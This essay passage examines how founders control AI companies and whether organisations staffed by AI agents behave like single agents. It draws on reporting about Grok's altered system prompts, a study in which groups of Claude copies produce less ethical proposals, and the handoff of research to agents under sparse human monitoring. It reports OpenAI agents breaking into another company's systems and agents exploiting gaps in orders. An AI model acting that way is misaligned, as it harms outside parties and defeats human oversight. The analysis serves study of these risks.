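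Zuckerberg's wishes partly explain this. *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids* says Reuters reported that he had told his staff to make the chatbots as engaging as possible, after more cautious versions seemed "boring". Meta did not comment on his role. In Herbert Simon's terms, Zuckerberg had fixed one premise of the decision, and people below him supplied the rest. An outsider who knew what he wanted could have predicted that Meta's chatbots would flirt more than its rivals' did, but would hardly have predicted that Meta's written rules would allow them to flirt with children. Meta disowned that permission as soon as it became public.

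Zuckerberg quite possibly never saw the page. Reading the standards would have taken most of a day, and Meta had about 76,000 employees that summer. If he worked 3,000 hours a year, he had a little over two minutes a year for each of them.

Meta later changed its chatbots to block romantic conversations with teenagers, and conversations about self-harm, as The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) reports. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle wider concerns about children's safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta had spent years resisting shareholders who raised the subject at its annual meetings. Those shareholders could not win a vote that Zuckerberg opposed. Founder control had therefore made it easy to predict that complaints from investors would achieve little,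 and that pressure from journalists and courts might achieve more.

### Musk and Grok

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI, and its chatbot, Grok, answers questions on his social network, X. SpaceX, another company he controls, bought xAI in February 2026. That month Musk also reorganised xAI after two more co-founders said they were leaving (Axios).

Outsiders can learn about Musk from his conduct at other companies. In February 2023, a few months after he bought Twitter (now X), one of his posts drew fewer views than one by President Biden. The newsletter Platformer reported that about 80 engineers worked on the problem overnight and raised the ranking of his posts by a factor of 1,000. A forecaster who remembered this would have expected xAI's engineers to adjust Grok when Musk disliked its answers.

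In July 2025, a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it named misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day Grok's answer was low birth rates, a subject he often raises. The New York Times then put 41 political questions to different versions of Grok and found that updates since May had moved more than half of its answers to the right and about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, to the left. Musk had the power to order a change in Grok's politics, but his engineers could not make exactly the change he wanted.

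Two incidents earlier that year are harder to attribute to him. Both involved Grok's system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation.

In February 2025 users discovered an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's co-founders, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and who, he said, had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. He said the employee had made the change without asking anyone and that Musk was not involved. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions, such as ones about baseball. xAI said that somebody had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the prompt in the early hours of 14 May, but it did not name the person. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had made similar claims about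 the country many times.

These incidents have three possible explanations, and the public evidence does not settle which is right. If the employees acted entirely alone, founder control did not extend to a few lines of text that shaped answers to millions of people. If Musk asked for the changes, he was in control and xAI misled the public. The employees may also have guessed what Musk would like and tried to provide it. Stephen Krasner similarly argued that departments consider a president's values even when the president is not watching.

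Knowing Musk's opinions would have helped a forecaster on any of these readings, because both changes favoured his side of an argument. But the forecaster could not have predicted from those opinions when the changes would happen or how clumsy the results would be. Grok discussed South Africa with people who had asked about baseball, which Musk presumably did not want.

A third failure, in July, was closer to what Musk had said he wanted. He had complained that Grok was too politically correct, and on 8 July it praised Hitler in public replies on X. This time xAI blamed a software update that had brought back old instructions, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people. The founder's general preference, once written into an instruction, could produce this outcome without anyone wanting it.

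Grok itself sometimes used a form of the single-agent model. When users asked the version released that July for its opinion on a controversial subject, it occasionally searched for Musk's posts before answering. According to xAI, Grok had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own but belonged to xAI, so it looked up what the company or Musk might have said.

### Seven founders and a trust

Anthropic's seven founders share control of it through a company they own, Founder LLC. This company holds a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, however many other shares Anthropic issues. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, so any four can decide how it is voted, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore needs the votes of three other founders. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is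 also a founder.

The founders own roughly a tenth of the company and have promised to give most of their wealth away. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, calculates that each founder could give away 98 per cent of their shares and still keep a say over the controlling vote. If most of the founders cannot agree, the special share follows the public shareholders' vote. That should be rare while all seven founders vote, because one side of a yes-or-no question must then have at least four votes.

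A second body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses most of the board. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

| Who | What they can do | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Any four founders | Control 50.1 per cent of ordinary shareholder votes, including those for the minority of directors | Choose the majority of directors |
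| The trustees | Elect and remove the majority of directors | Run the company or dismiss the chief executive themselves |
| The board | Appoint and dismiss the chief executive | Stop the trust from replacing most of its members |
| Public shareholders | Share the other 49.9 per cent of the votes | Outvote the founders |

On paper, then, the trustees could replace enough directors to have Amodei dismissed, provided the new directors agreed. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* stresses that this power is indirect. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's designers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that a large enough majority of stockholders could act as a check on the trustees, and that the majority required would grow over time. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a special class of shares gives employees votes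 on certain matters, and the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees vote with them.

Employees would matter even without such shares, as they did when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. If Anthropic's trustees opposed its chief executive, his six co-founders might support him, and the trustees would also face a staff whose wealth depends on the company's value. A forecaster should probably give more weight to whether the founders agree with one another than to the trust's formal powers.

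Anthropic's seven founders seem to agree so far. They all left OpenAI, and The Straits Times reports that they have stayed united for the five years since. A group like that can behave much like one person, which may be why Anthropic's safety decisions were easier to explain by a single aim than OpenAI's. But seven people who vote can still face the discursive dilemma, and one founder who changes sides can reverse a four-to-three vote.

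The arrangement will eventually end. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that if Founder LLC has fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the special share without paying for it. The trust would normally keep its right to choose most of the board, so anyone predicting what Anthropic will do twenty years from now would then have to study its trustees.

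### The dispute over Anthropic's opinions

In November 2026 the press argued about what Anthropic believed. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that "some employees" had reached a consensus that humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. The article cited unnamed sources who knew about discussions inside the company, and a slide from several years earlier, disclosed in a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". A spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control of AI, and that Anthropic trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

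Amodei answered the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that the old argument against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI" (NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reprints much of the post). He distinguished governing a society, which he thinks AI should never do, from tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug.

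The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* noted that Dario Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. In February he had said that people would want AI to take over decisions on which lives and safety depend. His distinction covers that remark well enough, since driving a car is a safety-critical task. But in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* he imagined, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think people should be rewarded for, perhaps with criteria derived from human values. His distinction covers this less well, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing.

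A consensus among some employees is not the opinion of the company, whatever Amodei thinks. Mills did not say how many employees held the view. Anthropic has about 5,300 staff, so a hundred would be less than 2 per cent. By List and Pettit's standard, a company's opinions are those it reaches through its decision-making procedures, and nobody has reported that the founders or the board endorsed this one.

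Employees' views also matter, because employees train the models. Senior staff have disproportionate influence. Samuel Marks, who leads research on supervising advanced AI at Anthropic, wrote in September that senior employees at AI developers are generally more worried about human extinction than junior ones (reported in Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). If some of the people who write Claude's training instructions believed in a handover, a small group could influence Claude's conduct without any vote.

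Anthropic's public statements about danger also vary with the speaker. Evan Hubinger, a safety lead, wrote in September that staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". The share prospectus filed a month later mentions catastrophic and existential risks, but thezvi found that it covered them briefly and was written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. The founders' own statements should get the most weight, because the founders can act on what they say. Even those need some discounting. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, observed that Amodei published his denial six days after Anthropic's shares began trading, on a day when they had fallen below their offer price.

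### How much the person at the top matters

Meta, xAI and Anthropic are only three companies, and people notice founders who make dramatic decisions. Economists have measured the influence of top managers in much larger samples.

The best-known study is *Managing with Style* (2003), by Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar. A firm's results reflect both the firm and its managers, so they followed managers who had moved between firms. Their sample covered about 600 large American firms and just over 500 executives who had held top jobs in at least two of them, for at least three years each. If a firm makes more acquisitions after an executive arrives, and the executive's previous firm also made more under them, the habit probably belongs to the executive. Bertrand and Schoar first measured how much of the variation in each policy was explained by the firm, the year and the firm's finances,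 and then how much more was explained by who the managers were.

| | Variation explained without the managers | With the managers added |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 91% | 96% |
| Number of acquisitions | 25% | 36% |
| Return on assets | 72% | 77% |

An executive at the 75th percentile raised a firm's return on assets by about 3 percentage points, and one at the 25th percentile lowered it by about the same amount. These effects are large, but differences between firms explained far more of the variation in investment and profitability than differences between executives did.

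These results are hard to interpret because boards choose their managers. A board that already wants to buy other companies may hire somebody known for doing so. Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce tested this in 2013 by looking at chief executives who left because of death, illness or ordinary retirement. Firms' policies changed no more than usual after these departures. They did change after boards forced chief executives out, as one would expect if boards replace managers to change course. This suggests that some of the "style" attributed to managers reflects what the board wanted.

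Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon avoided the problem in another way, by studying Danish firms whose chief executives went into hospital. This let them compare the same firm under the same chief executive, with and without that person present. Profits and investment fell when the chief executive was in hospital, but the absence of other senior executives had no similar effect. The effect was larger in growing firms, family-controlled firms and industries that rely on skilled people. AI developers are growing quickly and rely heavily on skilled people, so they may depend on their chief executives more than most companies do.

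For *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* (2020), Oriana Bandiera, Andrea Prat, Stephen Hansen and Raffaella Sadun recorded how 1,114 chief executives of manufacturing firms in six countries each spent a week, mostly by telephoning every day. They used an algorithm to place each executive on a scale between two patterns of behaviour. "Managers" spent more time on factory visits and one-to-one meetings with people in production or supply, while "leaders" spent more time in meetings with several senior people from different departments.

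Firms whose chief executives were one standard deviation closer to the "leader" pattern had about 7 per cent higher sales for the same number of workers. The difference appeared only about three years after the chief executive arrived. Bandiera and her colleagues concluded that no one pattern is best for every firm, and that some firms had hired the wrong kind of chief executive. A 7 per cent difference matters a lot to a company, but the differences between companies are much larger. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top of the productivity ranking makes about twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom.

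These studies mainly concern hired managers, who answer to a board that can dismiss them. Founders with voting control seldom move to another firm, so Bertrand and Schoar's method cannot separate Zuckerberg's effect from Meta's. A more relevant 2005 study by Renée Adams, Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira found that share returns varied more at large American companies whose chief executives had more power, measured partly by whether the chief executive was a founder. Those companies were more likely to do either very well or very badly. Knowing what a powerful founder thinks is therefore more useful for predicting what the company will do, but misjudging it leads to larger errors.

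### What reaches the founder

A founder can usually get a large, visible decision carried out. Buying a company, building a data centre or delaying a training run requires a modest number of people to follow an explicit order, and everyone can see whether they did. But most of what a company does is not the result of such orders. The founder of a company with tens of thousands of staff works inside the same kind of hierarchy that Robert Jackall described in *Moral Mazes*, and learns mainly what subordinates report.

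In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a set of AI models, with impressive benchmark results. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times after leaving that the team had "fudged" the results a little by using different models for different tests. He said Zuckerberg was very upset, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole organisation. LeCun had fallen out with Meta's new AI leadership, so there is reason to treat his account with some caution. If it is right, Zuckerberg had enough power to replace an entire division within weeks but could not tell from his position how good its models were.

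Zuckerberg had a similar problem with the metaverse. His enthusiasm secured the money but did not convince the staff. In the autumn of 2022, while he was refusing to cut its budget, the executive in charge complained in a memo, which The Verge published, that many of the employees building Meta's main virtual world hardly used it.

Some founders try to get around the hierarchy. Musk, for example, is known for questioning engineers directly, which removes several of the steps at which a warning can disappear. But people who deal directly with a powerful founder have even more reason to tell him what he wants to hear.

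How much founder control matters for AI may depend on whether powerful systems arrive in one large step or many small ones. If a company has to decide whether to switch on a model far more capable than its predecessors, the founders will make the decision, and outsiders should study what they believe about the model's dangers. But companies may also reach that level of capability through dozens of updates, none of which seems important enough to refer to the founders. People like those who approved Meta's 200 pages of chatbot rules would then make the decisions, and the founders might learn of them only afterwards, from the press.

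## Organisations staffed by AI agents

Mark Zuckerberg has time to spend only about two minutes a year with each of Meta's employees, so most of what the company does depends on people he never speaks to. AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser, might make a leader's limited time less of a constraint. A founder could give the same instructions to ten thousand copies of one model, none of which has a career to protect or an old quarrel with another department. Such a company might behave much more like a single agent, and a forecaster could predict what it would do by asking one copy.

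In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on a small scale. The team, most of whom work at Anthropic, gave the same jobs to one copy of Claude, Anthropic's model, and to groups of copies working together. The groups served the client better but strayed further from Anthropic's rules for how Claude should behave.

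### A consultancy of copies

The main experiment simulated a consulting firm. Each of its ten scenarios began with a client's request, for example from a regional bank that wanted more customers and higher profits. Shen and colleagues based the scenarios on cases that ten US federal agencies had brought against companies, so each request had at least one tempting answer that had already led to legal action against a real company. Countrywide Financial, a mortgage lender, had pursued the same goals as the bank through discriminatory lending.

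The consultants were all copies of one model, each given a different role description. Managers, such as a research director, oversaw the work. Specialists each analysed one area, such as costs, and interns each did a single task, such as searching the web. On each turn the agents emailed others on their contact lists, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. The copy working alone received the same request and a list of the roles, and had to imagine the consultants' discussion before writing anything.

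Another AI model graded the proposals from 1 to 7 on two sets of criteria, and the researchers rescaled the grades to run from 0 to 1. The business score covered six criteria, including innovation, cost savings and how soon the plan would work. The ethics score measured how well a proposal kept to Claude's constitution, the document Anthropic trains Claude to follow. It covered eight criteria drawn from that document, including discrimination, cruelty and personal freedom.

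Shen and colleagues also simulated a software team, in which a project manager divided up the work and programmers approved one another's code. The team wrote one program to recommend the 50 news articles that would attract the most views, where false stories tended to attract more. It wrote another to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home. The researchers scored the programs by running them rather than relying on a judge's opinion.

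The table shows how much higher or lower the groups scored than a lone copy. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 are successive versions of Claude.

| Task | Business score, Opus 4.1 | Ethics score, Opus 4.1 | Ethics score, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

In the consultancy, lone copies of Opus 4.1 scored higher on ethics than groups did. The lone copies sometimes refused to write a proposal and received a perfect ethics score for refusing, but this explains only about a fifth of the gap. Removing the refusals reduced the gap from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale. For a client that wanted to sell more painkillers, the lone copies' proposals averaged 5.16 and the groups' averaged 3.42. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written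 them also favoured the lone copies on ethics, by 0.72 to 0.38.

### Why the group did what one copy would not

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages and concluded that dividing up the work had narrowed what each agent thought about. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those that prepared financial projections or searched the web mostly did not. A lone copy, which worked on the whole problem, always considered the ethics. The programmers showed the same pattern. On the news task, a lone copy added fixed safeguards to its program, such as a filter for sensational headlines, in 30 of 50 attempts, while the groups relied on a language model's predictions alone in 37 of 50.

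That roles affect what people notice is an old idea, and the simulated consultants provide clearer evidence for it than Dearborn and Simon's study of 23 executives. Sales executives may notice sales problems because people who care about sales choose that career. The consultants had identical training and differed only in a few lines of instructions, so the differences in what they noticed must have come from their roles.

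The groups also had no way to make an objection count. When agents emailed their concerns, the others ignored the emails and then stopped writing to the objectors. Suppose each of eight agents would object to a proposal half the time, independently of the rest. If objectors drop out and the others carry on, the group produces a proposal 99.6 per cent of the time, because it fails only when all eight object (0.5⁸). If any one agent could block the proposal, the group would produce it only 0.4 per cent of the time. The rule for handling objections can therefore matter more than how many agents have scruples, although the real difference would be smaller because copies of one model probably object to the same things.

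In one attempt at the news task, an agent wrote a program that promoted as much misinformation as possible and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced program, yet it approved this one without comment. Shen and colleagues also tried adding simple reviews, which did not close the gap. They suggest that each agent assumed another was looking after the ethics, much as everyone at General Motors could assume that another committee was dealing with the ignition switch. Their account of the causes is less certain than their scores, because it rests mainly on reading transcripts.

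### From sixteen agents to a company

The simulated firms had between 3 and 16 agents. The researchers tried 90 arrangements, including hierarchies and flat structures, and found that the structure made little difference. That is weak evidence about companies with thousands of staff, where a warning may have to pass through five or six levels. The simulated firms also lacked lawyers, a reputation and a future to plan for, all of which make real companies more careful. The researchers chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so the results don't show how often such a conflict would arise in ordinary work.

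The gap also depends on the model. It nearly disappeared with Opus 4.5 in two of the three settings, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a group. The paper's original title, from April 2026, stated that AI organisations "are" more effective but less aligned. The revised title has "can be", which fits the evidence better.

A forecaster who tried to predict the consultancy's proposal by asking one copy of Opus 4.1 to write one would have been badly wrong. With Opus 4.5, the same method would have worked well for the consultancy and the hospital but failed for the news. Better training can therefore make a group behave like its members, but not yet reliably.

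### How far the handoff has gone

Real AI developers already have more agents than employees. About 30,000 were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, or nearly six for each of its 5,300 staff. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, use the word *handoff* for the process by which developers delegate all of their AI research and development to agents, including decisions about safety and release. The handoff is complete when agents build their successors with no human directing, reviewing or authorising the work. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, divide it into three parts:

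| What developers hand off | Examples | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | Writing code, preparing training data | Claude writes over 90 per cent of the code Anthropic adopts |
| Reviewing the work | Watching for harmful behaviour, checking quality | AI monitors do nearly all of it |
| Making decisions | Choosing research questions, approving a release | People still make the important ones |

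By November, OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 agent workdays for every human workday. The figure was 3.1 in mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). An agent workday is eight hours of running time, whether or not the agent succeeds. The report's November update estimates that agents complete 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeed 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models.

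Anthropic measures how much of its research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that this share rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Claude investigated how staff had done them, and a separate copy of Claude rated the AI's share of the work. The estimate therefore depends partly on Claude's judgement of its own contribution.

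In the second part of the handoff, people already review very little of the agents' work. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of that work each week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those flagged. From the flagging rate, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that there are 50 to 100 million records a week. People therefore read about one in every one to two million, which is less attention than General Motors' weekly screening meeting gave its cases.

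Pistillo and colleagues write in their summary that companies are increasingly handing high-level decisions to agents too. Their evidence is weaker here, and they later acknowledge that people still decide whether to train or release a model. An agent can lead the writing of a safety test with no say in whether the company releases the model. According to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) ("OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own"), OpenAI's specialists also attributed most of the key ideas behind its GPT-6 Astra models to people.

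But the right to approve a decision is only formal authority. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which researchers secretly told AI agents which option to favour, and the people working with those agents chose that option 86 per cent of the time, though some would presumably have chosen it anyway. In Aghion and Tirole's model of delegation, if a manager has a 5 per cent chance of knowing what the options are worth and an agent has a 95 per cent chance, the agent's choice prevails in about 90 per cent of cases (0.95 × 0.95).

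Competition gives developers a reason to reduce the time AI agents spend waiting for people. Claude's sessions at Anthropic spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person to respond. If the company removed all the waiting, the same work would take about a fifth of the time.

### Moving knowledge to the centre

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, by the economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), gives the best theoretical reason to expect AI to make companies more like single agents. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy, because much of the knowledge needed is local, momentary or hard to put into words, so decisions have to be made by the people on the spot who have it. The paper argues that AI weakens this argument by turning local knowledge into data that the centre can use, and by letting the centre process far more data.

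Their model can be illustrated with a chain of two cafés. A manager who learns what the neighbours like to eat increases profits, but no contract can specify that kind of effort, so the manager makes it only in expectation of a share of the gain. Ownership affects the share, because a manager who owns the café can carry on alone if negotiations with headquarters fail. Two numbers determine who should own it:

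- λ (lambda) is how many times more valuable the manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters controls both cafés and coordinates them.
- α (alpha) is the proportion of that effort's value, without such coordination, that the manager could obtain with no help from headquarters.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the profits by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds over every order in which the parties could join. The part of the manager's reward that depends on ownership is proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés, and to 1/6 + α/2 if the managers do. It is larger under headquarters' ownership when λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters also has at least as much reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is better for the whole chain whenever this condition holds. If α is 0.2, the condition holds when coordination makes effort more than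 1.6 times as valuable.

All this assumes that headquarters can use what the manager knows. If only the manager knows local tastes, a café is useless to headquarters without that manager, so headquarters can't coordinate the two cafés by owning them. Local ownership is then always better, as Hayek thought. Once sales records and AI models capture the same knowledge, headquarters can use it too, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

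The second change concerns attention. Suppose the chain has *N* cafés and headquarters can keep track of only *K* of them. Central ownership is then better if λ is greater than (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)). For ten cafés and an α of 0.2, the threshold falls quickly as headquarters' capacity grows:

| Cafés headquarters can keep track of | λ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
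| 10 | 1.2 |

This argument applies to several of the failures at companies run by people. At General Motors, a system that read the files of every department might have connected the stalls to the airbags by 2005. At OpenAI, agents may be spreading knowledge, on a small scale, that used to stay within teams. Researchers there now post fewer requests for technical help to other teams, and one team has stopped holding help sessions because so few people came. But colleagues who no longer need to ask each other for help may learn less about what other teams are doing.

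Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's clearest example is Mrs. Fields Cookies, where in the 1980s software at headquarters sent each shop instructions on when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. A founder said that managers were there to carry out the plan and not to make it. Most of the other evidence concerns the size of firms. In American retailing, the four largest companies' share of sales has risen from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to more than 40 per cent. Market share is weak evidence of who makes decisions inside a firm, and in Bloom and colleagues' survey of manufacturers, larger firms delegated more.

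The model also describes parties who could own assets separately and bargain over them, whereas a department at OpenAI owns nothing and its bosses can already overrule it. The part of the argument about attention carries over best, but it matters whose attention it is. If an AI system reads everything and gives the chief executive a one-page summary, control has moved to the centre, but the AI system may hold much of it.

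Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions will stay local. People still handle rare cases better than AI does, some choices have to be made faster than a message can travel, and the law may require a human to decide. They expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking part of the economy.

### Orders that nobody refuses

Replacing staff with agents would also remove people who might defy their leaders, as OpenAI's employees did in November 2023 when they signed a letter threatening to resign. Their threat would have been weaker if agents could have kept ChatGPT running. When OpenAI asked its researchers in 2026 what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. Leaders who could manage with that many fewer people would have less reason to give in to such a threat.

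Agents can refuse too, as the lone copies of Opus 4.1 did, but their employer can change their instructions. Shen and colleagues told some of their consultants to ignore ethics, and as the share of these agents rose, the proposals became better for business and scored worse on ethics. An employer with access to a model's training could go further. But if the training makes a model firmly refuse some order, every copy will probably refuse it, without anyone having to organise a letter. The people who train the model would then have the power to block the order.

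A company staffed by copies of one AI model is more consistent, but its leaders don't necessarily have more control over it. An edit like the one that made Grok talk about South Africa could change how the whole workforce behaves overnight, whether or not the founder knew about it.

Agents can also do things that nobody in the company chose. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into another company's systems. An agent that pursues a narrow goal, such as a high score on a test, may do harm that any manager would have forbidden if asked. Managers may not be quick enough to stop it. Pistillo and colleagues describe another incident in which a monitor flagged an OpenAI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to end the run.

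### Telling the two apart

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest testing whether decisions move up the hierarchy in firms that adopt AI. Researchers could repeat Bloom and colleagues' interviews with managers before and after adoption. If managers lose autonomy fastest in the firms that use the most AI, that would support the prediction that control becomes more central. If managers keep their autonomy, or hand their decisions to agents that headquarters rarely checks, that would count against the prediction.

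Pistillo and colleagues propose a more direct test of who is in charge at AI developers. A company would slip deliberately flawed proposals from agents into the decisions it reserves for people, and count how many the people reject. American airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by adding images of fake weapons to their X-ray displays. Leaders who caught nearly all the flawed proposals would have real authority over their agents. If the leaders approved most of the flawed proposals, an outsider would learn more from studying the agents than from studying the leaders.

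What happens after an order is also useful evidence. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted where its staff could run Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. Over the next week the computing power used for one kind of training on Astra fell by 59 per cent, but about 85 per cent of the freed capacity went to other models. Researchers had followed the order and found other uses for the chips. This was harmless if the aim was to secure Astra, but it would have defeated an attempt to slow research down. If AI agents come to make such allocations, the view that AI makes a company more like a single agent would gain support if they followed an order's purpose even where its wording left a gap, and lose support if they kept looking for gaps.

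Outsiders can give the same task to a single copy of a current model and to a group of copies, as Shen and colleagues did. If the single copy and the group keep giving similar answers as groups grow from sixteen agents to thousands, asking one copy will be a useful way to predict what an organisation made of them will do. The obstacle is that developers often use models internally before releasing them, with instructions that outsiders never see.
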